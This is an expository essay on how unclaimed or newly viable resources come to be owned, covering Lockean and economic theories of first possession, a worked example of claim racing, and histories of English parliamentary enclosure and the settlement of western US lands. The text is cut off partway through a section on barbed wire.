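# Who gets unclaimed and newly viable resources when a technological elite can reach them first

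## What counts as unclaimed, and how being first becomes ownership

A resource is unclaimed if the prevailing law recognises no owner, whether or not people already use it. Minerals on the deep ocean floor, satellite orbits and the surface of the Moon are all unclaimed in this sense. Forests and grazing land where people had lived for centuries were once unclaimed too, because the states that took over the territory did not count those people as owners.

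People rarely fight over unclaimed resources while they are worthless. They start when a new technology, price or law makes a resource worth exploiting, or newly viable. According to *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, crude oil mostly got in the way of farming before Colonel Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in August 1859, and people put little effort into defining who owned it. Successful refining and the rising price of whale oil gave them a reason to.

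When a resource first becomes viable, only a few firms, states or people have the machines, capital or knowledge to exploit it. They are its technological elite. They stand to gain the resource rent, which is what the resource earns beyond the full cost of exploiting it, including a normal return on capital. How much of the rent they keep depends largely on the rule that turns use, a filing or a payment into ownership.

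### Unused, or used by people the law does not count

"Unclaimed" covers two very different situations. In some cases, nobody uses the resource at all, as with the radio spectrum in the 1700s, which Haddock points out in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* nobody had imagined existed. In other cases, people were already hunting, grazing or farming, but the law of whoever governed or had just arrived gave their use no standing. These people are prior users, meaning they used or depended on a resource before it was allocated to someone else.

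Roman lawyers called a thing that belonged to nobody *res nullius*, and whoever took hold of it became its owner. The standard example was a wild animal, but Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, also includes goods taken from an enemy. From early on, then, the rule covered things that had an owner whom Roman law did not respect. Terra nullius, "land belonging to no one", applies the same idea to territory, which a state could acquire by occupying it, without a treaty or a conquest. Bouckaert describes the American West as unowned under the United States legal system but "not necessarily in terms of native American tribal systems". Haddock, who calls the underlying rule "mightiest possession", argues that the interior counted as unowned because the law did not recognise its earlier possessors, and that a rule favouring the first possessor helps only people who can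 call on somebody to enforce it.

Courts have since narrowed the doctrine of terra nullius. In its 1975 advisory opinion on Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice said that states in the 1880s had not regarded land inhabited by socially and politically organised peoples as terra nullius. In the *Mabo* case of 1992, Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine as a ground for denying native title.

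Outsiders also overlook prior users when they mistake a commons for open access. A commons is a resource shared by a defined group under rules that limit each member's use. Under open access, anyone may use a resource and nobody may exclude others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin blurred the two in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". In *Property Law*, Lueck and Miceli (2004) correct him by pointing out that the pastures of English villages belonged exclusively to groups of villagers.

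A commons, where a group can exclude outsiders, can yield more profit than open access. In Bouckaert's example, drawing water from a river in a dry region costs each user 10. With ten users, each gets 100 back. With fifty, each gets 60, and their combined profit peaks at 2,500. Under open access, newcomers keep arriving because 60 is still a good return on 10, and by the ninetieth user the return has fallen to 10 and the profit to zero. A group that stopped admitting members at fifty would keep the 2,500. Lueck and Miceli rank an ideal private owner above a commons and a commons above open access, but add that a commons can beat private ownership in practice because its members share the cost of keeping outsiders out.

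Open access drives profit to zero only if every user has the same costs. Users with better equipment keep earning rent, and Lueck and Miceli observe that they therefore have a reason to resist any move to restrict access. A technological elite may therefore want the resource to remain without property rights for a while.

### "Enough, and as good"

The best-known argument that taking a thing can make it yours comes from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke starts from the premise that God gave the world to mankind in common, but holds that each person owns his own body and therefore his labour. When a man gathers acorns, he mixes his labour with them, and they become his. He needs nobody's consent, because he would starve if he had to wait for all mankind to agree. By the same reasoning, a man also owns as much land as he tills, provided he can use what it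 produces.

Locke put two limits on taking from the commons. A person may take only what he can use before it spoils, and he must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Locke gives the example of a man who takes a long drink from a river, which harms nobody if the whole river is still there.

The result of this rule depends on where one applies it. Locke held that no one may enclose part of an English common without the consent of his fellow commoners, because the law of the land had left it common by agreement and because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. He then imagined a settler planting in "some in-land, vacant places of America". He knew that people already lived there, and wrote that the deer belongs to the Indian who killed it. But he treated the forest where the Indian hunted as waste because nobody had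 ploughed it, which left the hunter with no claim to the land.

Locke defended enclosure against the objection that it leaves other people with less land. He reckoned that ten enclosed acres yield as much as a hundred left to nature, so a man who encloses ten gives ninety back to mankind. This argument works if the people displaced can get the extra produce or use the ninety acres, but it offers them little if the encloser sells the produce elsewhere and his neighbours enclose the rest.

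Philosophers still disagree about how much the proviso demands. *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann, 2018) reports that right-libertarians take it to restrict first appropriation very little or not at all, while left-libertarians take it to entitle everyone to an equal share of what is unappropriated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, Robert Nozick, the best-known right-libertarian philosopher, sometimes read it as requiring only that a system of private property leave no one worse off than a system of common use would.

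Nozick's reading permits almost any private taking of a resource that most people cannot yet reach, because if common use would give them nothing, the taking leaves them no worse off. Under the equal-share reading, the technological elite must pay other people for their shares, which they own whether or not they could ever have exploited the resource. The river analogy fails on both readings when a resource has one best site, because whoever takes that site cannot leave another as good.

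### When anyone bothers to own a thing

Locke asked what justifies a claim, whereas economists have mostly asked when a claim becomes worth making. Their starting point is Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*. When one hunter kills an animal, other hunters have one fewer to catch, and nothing makes him take account of their loss. Owning the hunting ground would, because he would then bear the loss himself if he emptied it. But somebody has to mark the boundaries, watch them and turn trespassers away. Demsetz argues that property rights appear when the gain from excluding others exceeds the cost of doing so, usually because of new technologies and new markets.

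Demsetz's main evidence came from anthropologists' work on the Montagnais, a hunting people around Quebec. A missionary who wintered with them in 1633–34 left an account that shows no sign of private hunting land. Then Europeans began buying furs, the value of a beaver rose and people hunted far more of them. An observer in 1723 described hunters marking off territory by blazing trees with their crests, and by mid-century the allotments were fairly stable. The rules even allowed a starving man to kill and eat another's beaver, provided he left the fur and the tail. No such system developed on the southwestern plains. Demsetz attributes this to the animals there, which had no comparable commercial value and wandered so far that a boundary would have been hard to defend.

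The evidence fits Demsetz's theory, but it is a correlation across time and place, and Demsetz wrote that a rigorous test would take much more empirical work. The evidence also fits poorly with Locke's account, because within a few decades of the *Second Treatise*, people in North America who did not plough were marking out exclusive land.

Demsetz's theory does not account for delay or for who becomes the owner. Libecap (2006), in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, finds that people tend to settle the rules late, after much of the rent has gone, because they disagree about how serious the losses are and who should bear the cost of stopping them. Excluding others can bring large gains whether the owner is the village, the state or a company with better boats, so Demsetz's comparison of gains and costs does not determine which of them will own the resource.

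### Six ways to hand a resource out

First possession is the rule that whoever first takes, occupies or files for a resource gets the right to it. It rewards speed, which may come from skill, equipment, luck or living nearby. Libecap makes a fair case for the rule, arguing that early users often know the resource best and have already invested money in it, and that no official has to guess how large a claim should be. Regulators still apply the rule without naming it. Lueck and Miceli argue that they do so when they divide fishing quotas according to past catches. Read literally, the rule should favour prior users over everyone else, and it does wherever the law treats their kind of use as possession.

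A political grant rewards influence, or service to the government that makes it. *The Public Domain and Nineteenth Century Transfer Policy* (Anderson and Martin, 1987) describes how United States land policy gradually shifted from auctions to grants for politically favoured groups. Such grants can bring something useful in return, as when railroad companies received land for building lines that, as Haddock notes, would not have been profitable without it. A common form of political grant is the concession, in which a state gives exclusive rights to exploit a resource in an area for a period.

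When every member gets an equal share, the argument moves to who counts as a member. Libecap sees little economic loss from equal shares if owners can trade them cheaply. If they can't, plots of the wrong size can last a long time. Bleakley and Ferrie studied a land lottery in Georgia and found that the farm sizes drawn by the surveyors persisted to a considerable degree. A lottery allocates the resource by luck among the people its organisers let in. This removes any reason to hurry, but some of the resource goes to people with no plan for it.

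An auction gives the resource to the bidder who expects to earn the most from it and can raise the money. The seller collects much of the rent, which is why governments like spectrum auctions. But the state must first define and survey what it is selling, and be able to protect the buyer afterwards. Lueck and Miceli complain that scholars recommend auctions without examining those costs. Auctions also can't allocate resources that nobody has identified yet. The state must also have acquired title before it can sell, and Haddock remarks in a footnote that if seizing title makes a sovereign richer, other sovereigns will compete to seize it first, so the scramble recurs among states.

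Under public ownership with royalties, the public keeps title to the resource, and firms extract it and pay the government a royalty, either for each unit extracted or as a share of its value. Citizens benefit if the government spends the money on them, and firms are rewarded for extracting well instead of for arriving early. An auction raises money at the start, based on a forecast, whereas royalty income depends on what is actually extracted. But a royalty set too high makes poorer deposits unprofitable to work. For resources outside every state's territory, the nearest counterpart is common heritage, the legal principle that a resource belongs to humanity as a whole and that its benefits must be shared.

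### The cost of a race

When a resource belongs to whoever claims it first, people will spend money to be first, and they may spend as much as the resource is worth. The economist Yoram Barzel worked this out for inventions in 1968. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes two forms of this waste. If a person can claim only what he extracts, such as a barrel of oil or a fish, people overuse the resource, as on Bouckaert's river. If he can claim the whole stock at once, the resource stays intact, but people claim it too early.

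A hypothetical deposit illustrates how the early claiming happens. It would yield a rent of $1 million a year today, and that rent grows at 3% a year. Investors discount future money at 5% a year. For a one-time cost of $100 million, a claimant can establish an enforceable claim and own the rent permanently.

A claimant without rivals would wait until year 54, when the annual rent reaches $5 million. Before then, each year of delay loses less in rent than the $5 million it saves in interest (5% on $100 million). In year 54 the future rent is worth $250 million, so the claimant makes a net gain of $150 million, or about $10 million in today's money.

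Now suppose several identical firms are watching the same deposit. None can safely wait until year 54, because a rival could claim it in year 53 and still make about $145 million. Another firm could pre-empt that rival in year 52, and so on back to the year when the claim is worth exactly the $100 million it costs. A rent growing at 3% and discounted at 5% is worth fifty times its current annual amount, so the deposit is claimed in year 23, when the rent reaches $2 million, and the winner gains nothing.

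Lueck and Miceli give the best date as ln(*rC*/*R*)/*g* and the racing date as ln((*r* − *g*)*C*/*R*)/*g*, where *R* is the starting rent, *g* is its growth rate, *r* is the discount rate and *C* is the claiming cost. In this example, the dates are (ln 5)/0.03 and (ln 2)/0.03.

The outcome changes when one firm has better technology. Say its cost is $60 million while everyone else's is still $100 million. It could break even as early as year 6, but it can wait until just before its rivals move in year 23. It then pays $60 million for something worth $100 million, a gain of about $40 million at that date. Without rivals it would have waited until year 37, so rivalry still reduces its profit, though not by much.

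| Leader's claiming cost (rivals: $100m) | When it claims | Gain at that date | Gain in today's money | Best possible gain in today's money, with no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m (no lead) | Year 23 | $0 | $0 | $10.3m |
| $60m | Just before rivals, year 23 | About $40m | $12.6m | $14.4m |
| $40m | Just before rivals, year 23 | About $60m | $18.9m | $18.9m |

At $40 million, the leader's best date is the same as the date on which its rivals would move, so the race costs it nothing. A technological lead thus reduces the waste from racing, but it also gives one firm the whole gain. Bouckaert stresses that the outcome depends on the gap between the lowest-cost claimant and the next lowest, however many higher-cost claimants there are. The table omits losses to anyone who was already using the site, so an allocation can appear to involve no waste even if it leaves those people with nothing.

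Economists disagree about how much racing wastes in practice. Libecap cites Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, for the criticism that similar claimants will race until they have used up the rent, and answers that unequal claimants will not if their rights are secure and permanent. Lueck and Miceli list other scholars who have found little such waste in mining, patents and the early broadcast spectrum. Allen (2020) resolves part of the disagreement by writing that first possession brings full dissipation "at the margin". The last claimant to find it worth entering gains nothing, but a much better-placed one can still gain a lot. On whether people do spend money on speed, Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, analysed more than 73,000 homestead claims and found that claimants raced faster where the land was better or racing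 was cheaper.

The leader's gain also depends on where its lead came from. If any firm could pay to lower its cost to $60 million, all of them would, and they would then race each other back to year 6 and again gain nothing. Lueck and Miceli treat that as an extreme case, since talent and luck are hard to equalise. Still, the money firms spend to get a lead is part of the cost of the race, and the table does not count it.

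### Claims on paper

The law can change the race by changing what counts as possession. In the example, most of the $100 million might be the cost of building a mine. If a form and a small fee were enough to secure the deposit, somebody would file today and could then wait until year 54, the best date to build. Lueck and Miceli think the law often works like this, letting people establish claims cheaply before a costly race begins.

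The drawback is that people can file paper claims, which hold priority over a resource they may never use. Filing costs almost nothing, so whoever hears about a deposit first can claim it and a thousand others. The usual remedy is a diligence rule, under which a claim lapses or shrinks unless the holder works it by set dates. In Locke's version, if the grass rotted on enclosed ground, the ground counted as waste again and anyone could take it. Modern law has "use-it-or-lose-it" rules for minerals, water and trademarks. Libecap values such conditions because they separate people who can use the asset from people who cannot.

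However, a diligence rule can bring back the early spending that cheap claims avoid. If the holder of the example deposit must build by year 30 or lose it, the right is worth about $5 million in today's money, half of what it would be worth without a deadline. If the deadline is year 20, building loses money and an honest holder gives the claim up. Whoever sets the dates has to weigh idle claims against premature mines. Limiting how long the title lasts can also reduce early spending. Haddock shows that this works because a shorter title is worth less, so claimants will sacrifice less to get it early.

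### What AI and robotics change

Artificial intelligence and robotics can change who is first, most directly by helping firms find resources. A firm with the best software for interpreting geological surveys may know of a deposit that its rivals have overlooked. Under first possession, it can then file quietly or wait, without racing anyone. Haddock notes, however, that a cautious firm cannot be sure what its rivals know and may still claim too early. An auction would also leave the better-informed firm with an advantage, because it only has to beat the second-highest bid and keeps the difference between that bid and the deposit's true value.

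Robots can also work where people cannot, at great depth or pressure, in extreme heat, or in a vacuum. A firm without these robots effectively cannot claim such a site at any price, so it never will. A firm that has them can act like a claimant without rivals, taking its time and keeping the full gain. These places may already have users who depend on them from a distance, which is easy to miss because few people live there.

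Finally, automation can make exploitation cheaper or faster. Lower costs bring forward the best date to claim, even for a firm that faces no competition. In the example, that date moves from year 54 to year 37 if the cost falls to $60 million, and to today if it falls to $20 million. Greater speed lets one firm claim more sites. If it can prepare fifty claims in the time its rivals need for one, it can repeat its gain fifty times. Rivals may well copy the technology within a few years, but if the titles are perpetual, they will have to buy those sites from the firm that claimed them first.

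## English common land, 1604 to 1914

Enclosure turned land that English villagers used together into separate farms, each with one owner and usually its own hedge or fence. Landowners had enclosed land by private agreement since the Middle Ages, but they could enclose a whole parish (usually a village and its land) only if all of them agreed. An act of Parliament could override those who refused. Parliament passed the first enclosure act in 1604 and the last in 1914, with most passed between 1750 and 1830. *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?* (Duan, 2024) counts 5,265 acts from 1730 to 1850, covering about 6.8 million acres, or roughly a fifth of England.

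Unlike the deep seabed, common land had a legal owner, usually the lord of the manor, and other people held enforceable rights over it. But many villagers used it without any right a court would uphold, and enclosure affected them much as if the land had been unclaimed.

### Who used the land, and by what right

More than a third of English parishes still had open fields and commons in 1750, according to a Hoover Institution essay. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) uses the example of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, which had three huge fields without internal fences. Farmers owned their land outright, in narrow strips scattered across all three fields. After the harvest, the village's animals grazed the stubble together. People also used the meadows, marsh and rough pasture beyond the fields to keep livestock, cut turf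 and gorse for fuel, and dig clay, sand and stone.

Few parishes were still as open as Barton. In Elmstone Hardwicke, Gloucestershire, farmers had fenced off pieces of land over generations, and by 1838 one of the main farms was 72% enclosed. The rest of it was in the open fields or in claims on the commons.

The right to graze animals usually belonged to whoever owned strips in the fields or one of certain cottages, so a labourer who rented such a cottage grazed his cow under his landlord's right. Other villagers relied on custom. In *Gateward's Case* (1607), the judges ruled that people could not claim a right of common merely because they lived in a place. A family could therefore have cut fuel on the same marsh for a century and still have had no legal claim to it. Poor families, mostly women and children, also gleaned, gathering the grain left on the ground after harvest. In 1788 the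 Court of Common Pleas held in *Steel v Houghton* that nobody had a general right to glean at common law, although gleaning went on in many villages.

### How an enclosure went through

The larger landowners began an enclosure by hiring a lawyer to draft a bill. They held a public meeting and had to fix a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then petitioned Parliament and supplied a list of every landowner, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, objected or was neutral.

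Parliament counted consent to enclosure by the value of land, so one large owner could outvote dozens of small ones. Before 1836 it had no fixed threshold, but the usual figure was three-quarters or four-fifths. The General Enclosure Act of 1836 set it at two-thirds. People without land had no vote, though anyone who expected to lose by a bill could petition against it.

A committee of MPs, mostly from the same county or its neighbours, checked the bill against a long list of rules and heard objections. If both Houses passed it, the commissioners named in the bill, usually three, took over. A surveyor mapped the parish, and the commissioners held meetings where people came to prove their rights. At Barton, they rejected between 12% and 15% of the claims on the commons. The commissioners then published an award, which gave each successful claimant a compact plot and laid out new roads. At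 Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the award came just over three years after the commissioners' first meeting in 1782.

The landowners paid for all this in proportion to their holdings. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Michael Turner of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and he needed the money before he saw any benefit. Fencing was especially hard on small owners because smaller plots need more fence per acre. A square plot of one acre needs about 278 yards of fence, while a square plot of 100 acres needs about 28 yards per acre.

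Some owners gained land in the process. Farmers owed a tithe, originally a tenth of their produce, to the church or to a private person who had acquired the right to it. Commissioners often gave tithe owners land in place of the tithe, commonly about a fifth of the open fields, and the other owners paid to fence it. At Barton the tithe owners, the Uppleby family, received 1,161 acres this way. After the award, the Upplebys and two members of the Graburn family owned 63% of the parish.

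New farming methods raised the value of a consolidated farm. Turnips and clover restored the soil between grain crops, so farmers no longer had to leave a field empty. Grain prices also rose steeply during the wars with France. Demsetz's theory predicts this pattern. But the large landowners had no technology their neighbours lacked, since anyone could buy turnip seed. They were an elite because they held most of the votes and could pay for lawyers, surveyors and fences.

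### What enclosure did to harvests and landownership

Arthur Young, the best-known agricultural writer of the time, thought he could see the effect of enclosure by comparing two neighbouring villages in Cambridgeshire. As Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) recount in an earlier version of their paper, Young found that Hardwicke, which still had open fields, grew 16 bushels of wheat an acre, while Childersley, which was enclosed, grew 24 on what he described as the same soil. The villages may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that enclosure raised yields.

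Heldring and colleagues assembled data on England's roughly 15,000 parishes and all 5,383 enclosure acts. They took crop yields from surveys that officials made after the 1836 tithe reform. The surveys included wheat yields for 3,641 rural parishes, 1,163 of which had enclosed by act since 1750. After allowing for soil, location and size, they found that the enclosed parishes grew only about 3% more wheat per acre than the others.

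That comparison probably understates the effect. Many parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land piecemeal, so they already had most of the benefit and little reason to pay for an act. A fair test would compare parishes that stood to gain equally but differed in whether they got an act, for reasons unrelated to their farming.

The researchers found such a reason in the parliamentary committees. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed, often on points of procedure, and the MPs on each committee had considerable discretion over how strictly to apply the rules. For each parish, the researchers calculated what share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes had passed, leaving out the parish itself. They used this pass rate as a proxy for how lenient a committee the parish could expect. A parish was 58 percentage points more likely to enclose if every petition in its area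 had passed than if every one had failed. The researchers then estimated the effect of enclosure using only the differences in enclosure that the pass rate predicted, a method called instrumental variables.

By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by an estimated 57% (0.45 on a logarithmic scale). The estimate is imprecise: with the most cautious standard error in the paper, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 127% (0.08 to 0.82 on the same scale).

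Enclosure also concentrated ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. The average Gini coefficient for land value was already 0.74, counting tenants who owned nothing, and enclosure raised it by 0.22.

These results depend on the assumption that the pass rate affected a parish's farming only through enclosure. In support, the researchers show that the pass rate is unrelated to the parish's wealth or population in 1525, its suitability for wheat, or the number of MPs and nobles who lived there in 1700. The result also holds when they leave out the 100 or so nearest parishes, but it falls to zero as they leave out more. That decline fits their account, because distant parishes had different MPs, but it would also appear if farming and pass rates happened to vary together by region.

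The 2022 version has the same two headline figures. The May 2024 version adds a second test, which uses records of charity-owned land to track rents on individual plots over time. Rents on enclosed plots rose by about 25% relative to rents on plots that stayed open. This version also finds that the share of men working in manufacturing was about a third higher in enclosed parishes, though this simple comparison doesn't show that enclosure was the cause. People who left enclosed parishes were more likely to go to the industrial north, mainly because parishes enclosed by act of Parliament tended to be closer to it. They were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing, so the evidence only partly supports Karl Marx's claim that enclosure drove villagers into the factories.

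### Why Robert Allen found so little

The economic historian Robert Allen reached a different conclusion in 1982, after comparing 231 farms that Young had described on a tour around 1770. He found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes. In a 1992 book, he estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 1.9%. Yet rents were much higher on enclosed land, and Allen concluded that enclosure had mostly moved income from farmers to landlords. Rents in open fields had lagged behind the land's value, and enclosure let landlords reset them.

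| Source | Comparison | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Young, 1808 | Two neighbouring villages | 50% in wheat yield |
| Robert Allen, 1992 | Enclosed and open parishes | 1.9% in wheat yield |
| Heldring and colleagues, plain comparison | Parishes with and without an act | 3% in wheat yield |
| Heldring and colleagues, pass-rate method | Parishes for which the chance of success decided whether to petition | 45% in wheat yield |
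| Heldring and colleagues, average effect | All parishes, including those with little to gain | About 11% in wheat yield |
| Heldring and colleagues, rents | The same plots before and after | About 7.5% in productivity |

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure effects on different parishes. The 45% applies to parishes that would petition only if they expected an easy committee. The method gives little weight to parishes that had little left to enclose, since they would not have petitioned anyway. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the average effect across all parishes is about three-quarters smaller. They attribute most of the gap between their plain comparison and their main result to this kind of selection, which also affects Allen's figures.

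The data also differ in date, since Young toured before most of the acts and the tithe surveys came after farmers had worked enclosed land for decades. Young met the farmers at the York races, but nothing else is known about how he chose their farms. A higher yield per acre does not necessarily mean higher productivity, because farmers may have used more labour and manure to get it.

The rent figures bring the two sides closer together. If land accounts for 30% of farming costs, a 25% rise in rent implies a productivity gain of about 7.5%, which is much nearer to Allen's result. The gain would be smaller still if landlords had been undercharging before enclosure, as Allen believed, because part of the 25% would then be a transfer from tenants. Overall, the evidence suggests that enclosure raised harvests substantially where the land was still mostly open and only slightly elsewhere. Landlords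 collected higher rents in both cases.

### Could villagers have managed without enclosure?

Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" would attribute low yields to overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had prevented overuse. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. An official counted the cows and fined offenders, and the pasture stayed productive for centuries. Ostrom found comparable arrangements in Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems. The lasting ones had clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. She also described commons that had failed, and argued that self-government can work under the right conditions.

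English villages managed their commons in much the same way, with manor courts that limited grazing and fined people who broke the limits. Heldring and colleagues nonetheless wrote in 2022 that their results did not support the idea that informal systems, "even in small, cohesive, and stable communities", could allocate shared resources efficiently. The summary of the 2024 version drops the quoted phrase but keeps the conclusion.

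The yield estimates from Heldring and colleagues don't quite support a conclusion against Ostrom. As both versions of their paper acknowledge, an enclosure act ended common rights but also consolidated scattered strips, settled disputed titles and built roads, and the yield figure covers the combined effect. Ostrom also asked whether users could keep a resource from ruin, while the yield figures reflect how well a village took up new crops. A system may protect a pasture well and still be slow to adopt a new crop. In the open fields, a farmer who sowed turnips on his own strip might lose them to his neighbours' sheep, because the neighbours had the right to graze them there after harvest. The whole village had to agree to change the rotation. Heldring and colleagues do find more turnips and more four-course rotation in enclosed parishes, but some historians, including Joan Thirsk, judged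 the open fields flexible and innovative.

### What happened to the commoners

The commissioners mostly followed the law. The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", but said it followed rules of property that property owners had made. Those rules compensated people for legal rights and usually gave nothing for customary ones. At Croston in Lancashire, the lords of the manor received almost 600 of the common's 800 acres. At Burton Latimer in Northamptonshire, house-dwellers and cottagers got about 73 acres in exchange for their rights across 800.

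Even a fair share of a common could be too small to be useful on its own. A cottager who had grazed a cow over hundreds of acres might receive less than one acre, which could not feed the cow. One commissioner told Young that in such cases "both cow and land are sold to the opulent farmer."

In *Commoners* (1993), the historian Jeanette Neeson tracked small landowners in Northamptonshire through tax records. According to Heldring and colleagues, she found that their number fell by 21% in parishes that enclosed and did not change in parishes that stayed open. This comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count because it allows for general trends among small farmers. Some owners in the enclosed parishes sold to pay for fences or to settle the cost of the tithe, and others sold because their land was no use without the common.

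Women and children did most of the work of using the commons, and the income it brought in never appeared in wage records. The economic historian Jane Humphries drew attention to this income, estimating in 1990 that the milk, butter and manure from one cow were worth about half of a male labourer's yearly earnings. Duan, who summarises her work, also cites an estimate that gleaning could bring in a quarter of a family's income. A household that lost this income depended much more on the husband's wage.

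Duan tested whether enclosure also reduced women's pay relative to men's, since large grain farms hired fewer dairymaids and preferred men for seasonal work. Using pay records from 37 counties, Duan finds that enclosure explains only about 6% of the widening in the pay gap between 1750–70 and 1796–1824. Alternative calculations give between 1.5% and just over 7%. The baseline is shaky because it rests on six observations, all from the north. Wages also leave out the loss Humphries emphasizes most, because the income a woman lost with her cow had never been paid as a wage.

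The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor replied in 2001 that most labourers had little to lose from enclosure. He used enclosure records and other local sources, mainly in the south and east Midlands, and found that few labourers held legal common rights and few kept cows. Most already lived by wages, so in his view parliamentary enclosure could not have turned a class of independent peasants into labourers.

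His evidence limits how widely Humphries's figure for a cow can apply. It is less relevant to fuel and gleaned grain, which families could gather without owning an animal or holding a legal right. It also doesn't contradict Neeson, who mostly counted people who owned some land. So many users received nothing because they had no legal right. Still, enclosure did not eliminate men's work in the countryside. Robert Allen estimates that the number of men in English and Welsh farming rose from 612,000 in 1750 to 985,000 in 1850, though the population was also growing quickly.

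### What slowed enclosure

Enclosers had to deal with everyone who held a legal right, which protected some commons for a long time. Under the Statute of Merton of 1235, a lord could fence off part of a common only if he left enough pasture for his free tenants, a rule that resembles Locke's "enough, and as good". Until Parliament provided a way to enclose without unanimous consent, a single owner could block a general enclosure. Even afterwards, parishes with many small owners tended to enclose later because there were more people to persuade and compensate.

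People without such rights could petition, but they also pulled down fences. The Economic History Society's *Reconsidering women’s role in enclosure protest* (2026) observes that research on productivity does little to explain this resistance. At West Haddon in Northamptonshire in 1765, organisers advertised a football match, and the crowd that came tore up and burned the new fences. The enclosure went ahead, and the number of landowners later fell by 18%. At Otmoor in Oxfordshire, villagers were still destroying fences in 1830, fifteen years after the act. When soldiers marched the arrested villagers through Oxford, a crowd at the town's fair freed them. Riots like these made enclosure slower and more expensive but seldom stopped it permanently.

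The Inclosure Act of 1845 made enclosure cheaper by handing it to a permanent national commission. It also required the commissioners to consider the health and convenience of local people, and let them reserve land for recreation and for poor families' gardens. By 1869 they had reserved only about 4,000 acres out of more than 600,000.

By 1865, most good farmland was already enclosed, and the remaining commons near cities were worth more as building land. Opposition now came from townspeople who wanted somewhere to walk. That year a group of lawyers, MPs and writers founded the Commons Preservation Society to fight enclosures in court. The Commons Act of 1876 required anyone proposing an enclosure to show that it would benefit the neighbourhood as well as the owners. It also provided a way to regulate a common without dividing it up, and few enclosures followed.

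The society's best-known campaign concerned Epping Forest, on the edge of London. The Crown's hunting rights had kept the forest free of fences, but in the 1850s and 1860s the Crown sold many of those rights to the lords of the surrounding manors, who began to enclose it. At Loughton, villagers had long cut branches for firewood each winter. Thomas Willingale, a labourer, kept cutting after the lord of the manor fenced the woods, and in 1866 magistrates jailed members of his family. The society paid for him to sue, but he died in 1870 and the case lapsed.

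The City of London Corporation then took up the fight. It had bought land nearby for a cemetery, which came with a legal right to graze cattle across the forest. It also had the money for a long lawsuit, and it sued in 1871. In 1874 the court ruled that the lords' enclosures were unlawful. The Epping Forest Act of 1878 made the Corporation the forest's guardian and opened the forest permanently to the public. The Act also ended the villagers' right to cut firewood, and Loughton received £7,000 in compensation.

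## Land and gold in the American West

English landowners had to deal with everyone who held a legal right in a common, whereas in the American West the federal government first made itself the owner of the land. It bought territory from France, took more from Mexico and pressed Native nations into treaties. It called this land the public domain and gave much of it away during the nineteenth century, with separate rules for farmers, railroads and miners.

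### Farms for settlers and grants for railroads

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres to any head of a household or anyone over 21, provided they were a citizen or had applied for citizenship and had never fought against the United States. Claimants paid about $18 in fees, lived on the land and farmed it for five years, then brought two witnesses to swear that they had. The act gave about 1.6 million people title to some 270 million acres, roughly a tenth of the country.

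The residence requirement was a diligence rule that also spread ownership, since a claimant could live on only one farm at a time. *Property Rights to Land and Agricultural Organization* compares the Midwest, where the government distributed small parcels that people traded freely, with the Argentine Pampas, where owners received large plots and seldom sold them. Farms in the Pampas stayed larger and specialised in ranching, and differences in soil and climate can't explain why.

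A 160-acre claim made a good farm in Iowa but was too small in the dry country farther west. John Wesley Powell, who surveyed the region for the government, estimated in 1878 that a family living off livestock there needed 2,560 acres. Many people got around the 160-acre limit by fraud. Ranchers paid their cowhands to file claims on plots along a stream, then bought the plots. Once a rancher had the water, nobody else could graze the miles of public land around it. Lumber companies used the same scheme to get forest, which an 1878 act sold in 160-acre lots. In 1905 a jury in Oregon convicted a serving US senator, John Mitchell, of taking money to help such claims through the Land Office.

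Fraud among ordinary homesteaders may not have been as widespread as historians long assumed. Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo traced individual claims in Nebraska for *Homesteading the Plains* (2017) and found signs of fraud in less than a tenth of them. The claimants they studied were mostly farmers, so the figure may not hold for timber or ranching country.

Railroads received land in strips along the track. Surveyors had divided the country into square-mile sections of 640 acres, and from 1864 the companies building the first transcontinental line got ten alternate sections on each side of the track for every mile they built. That came to 12,800 acres a mile, enough for 80 homesteads. The government kept the sections in between and doubled their price to $2.50 an acre, so on paper the grants cost it nothing. In all, fewer than a hundred companies received about 130 million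 acres, nearly half as much as all homesteaders together. The Northern Pacific alone got about 40 million, an area the size of New England.

Most of these railroad companies wanted settlers who would ship grain, and sold them farms on credit. They tended to sell forest in much larger tracts. In 1900 the lumberman Frederick Weyerhaeuser and his partners bought 900,000 acres of Washington timberland from the Northern Pacific for $6 an acre.

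### Barbed wire

Owning a farm on the plains did not keep other people's cattle off it. In many places a farmer could claim damages only if he had fenced his crops, and fences were expensive. *Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) reports that a wooden fence in Iowa cost between $0.91 and $1.31 a rod (16.5 feet) in 1871. Fencing the 640-rod boundary of a square homestead therefore cost between about $580 and $840, compared with $18 for the land itself.

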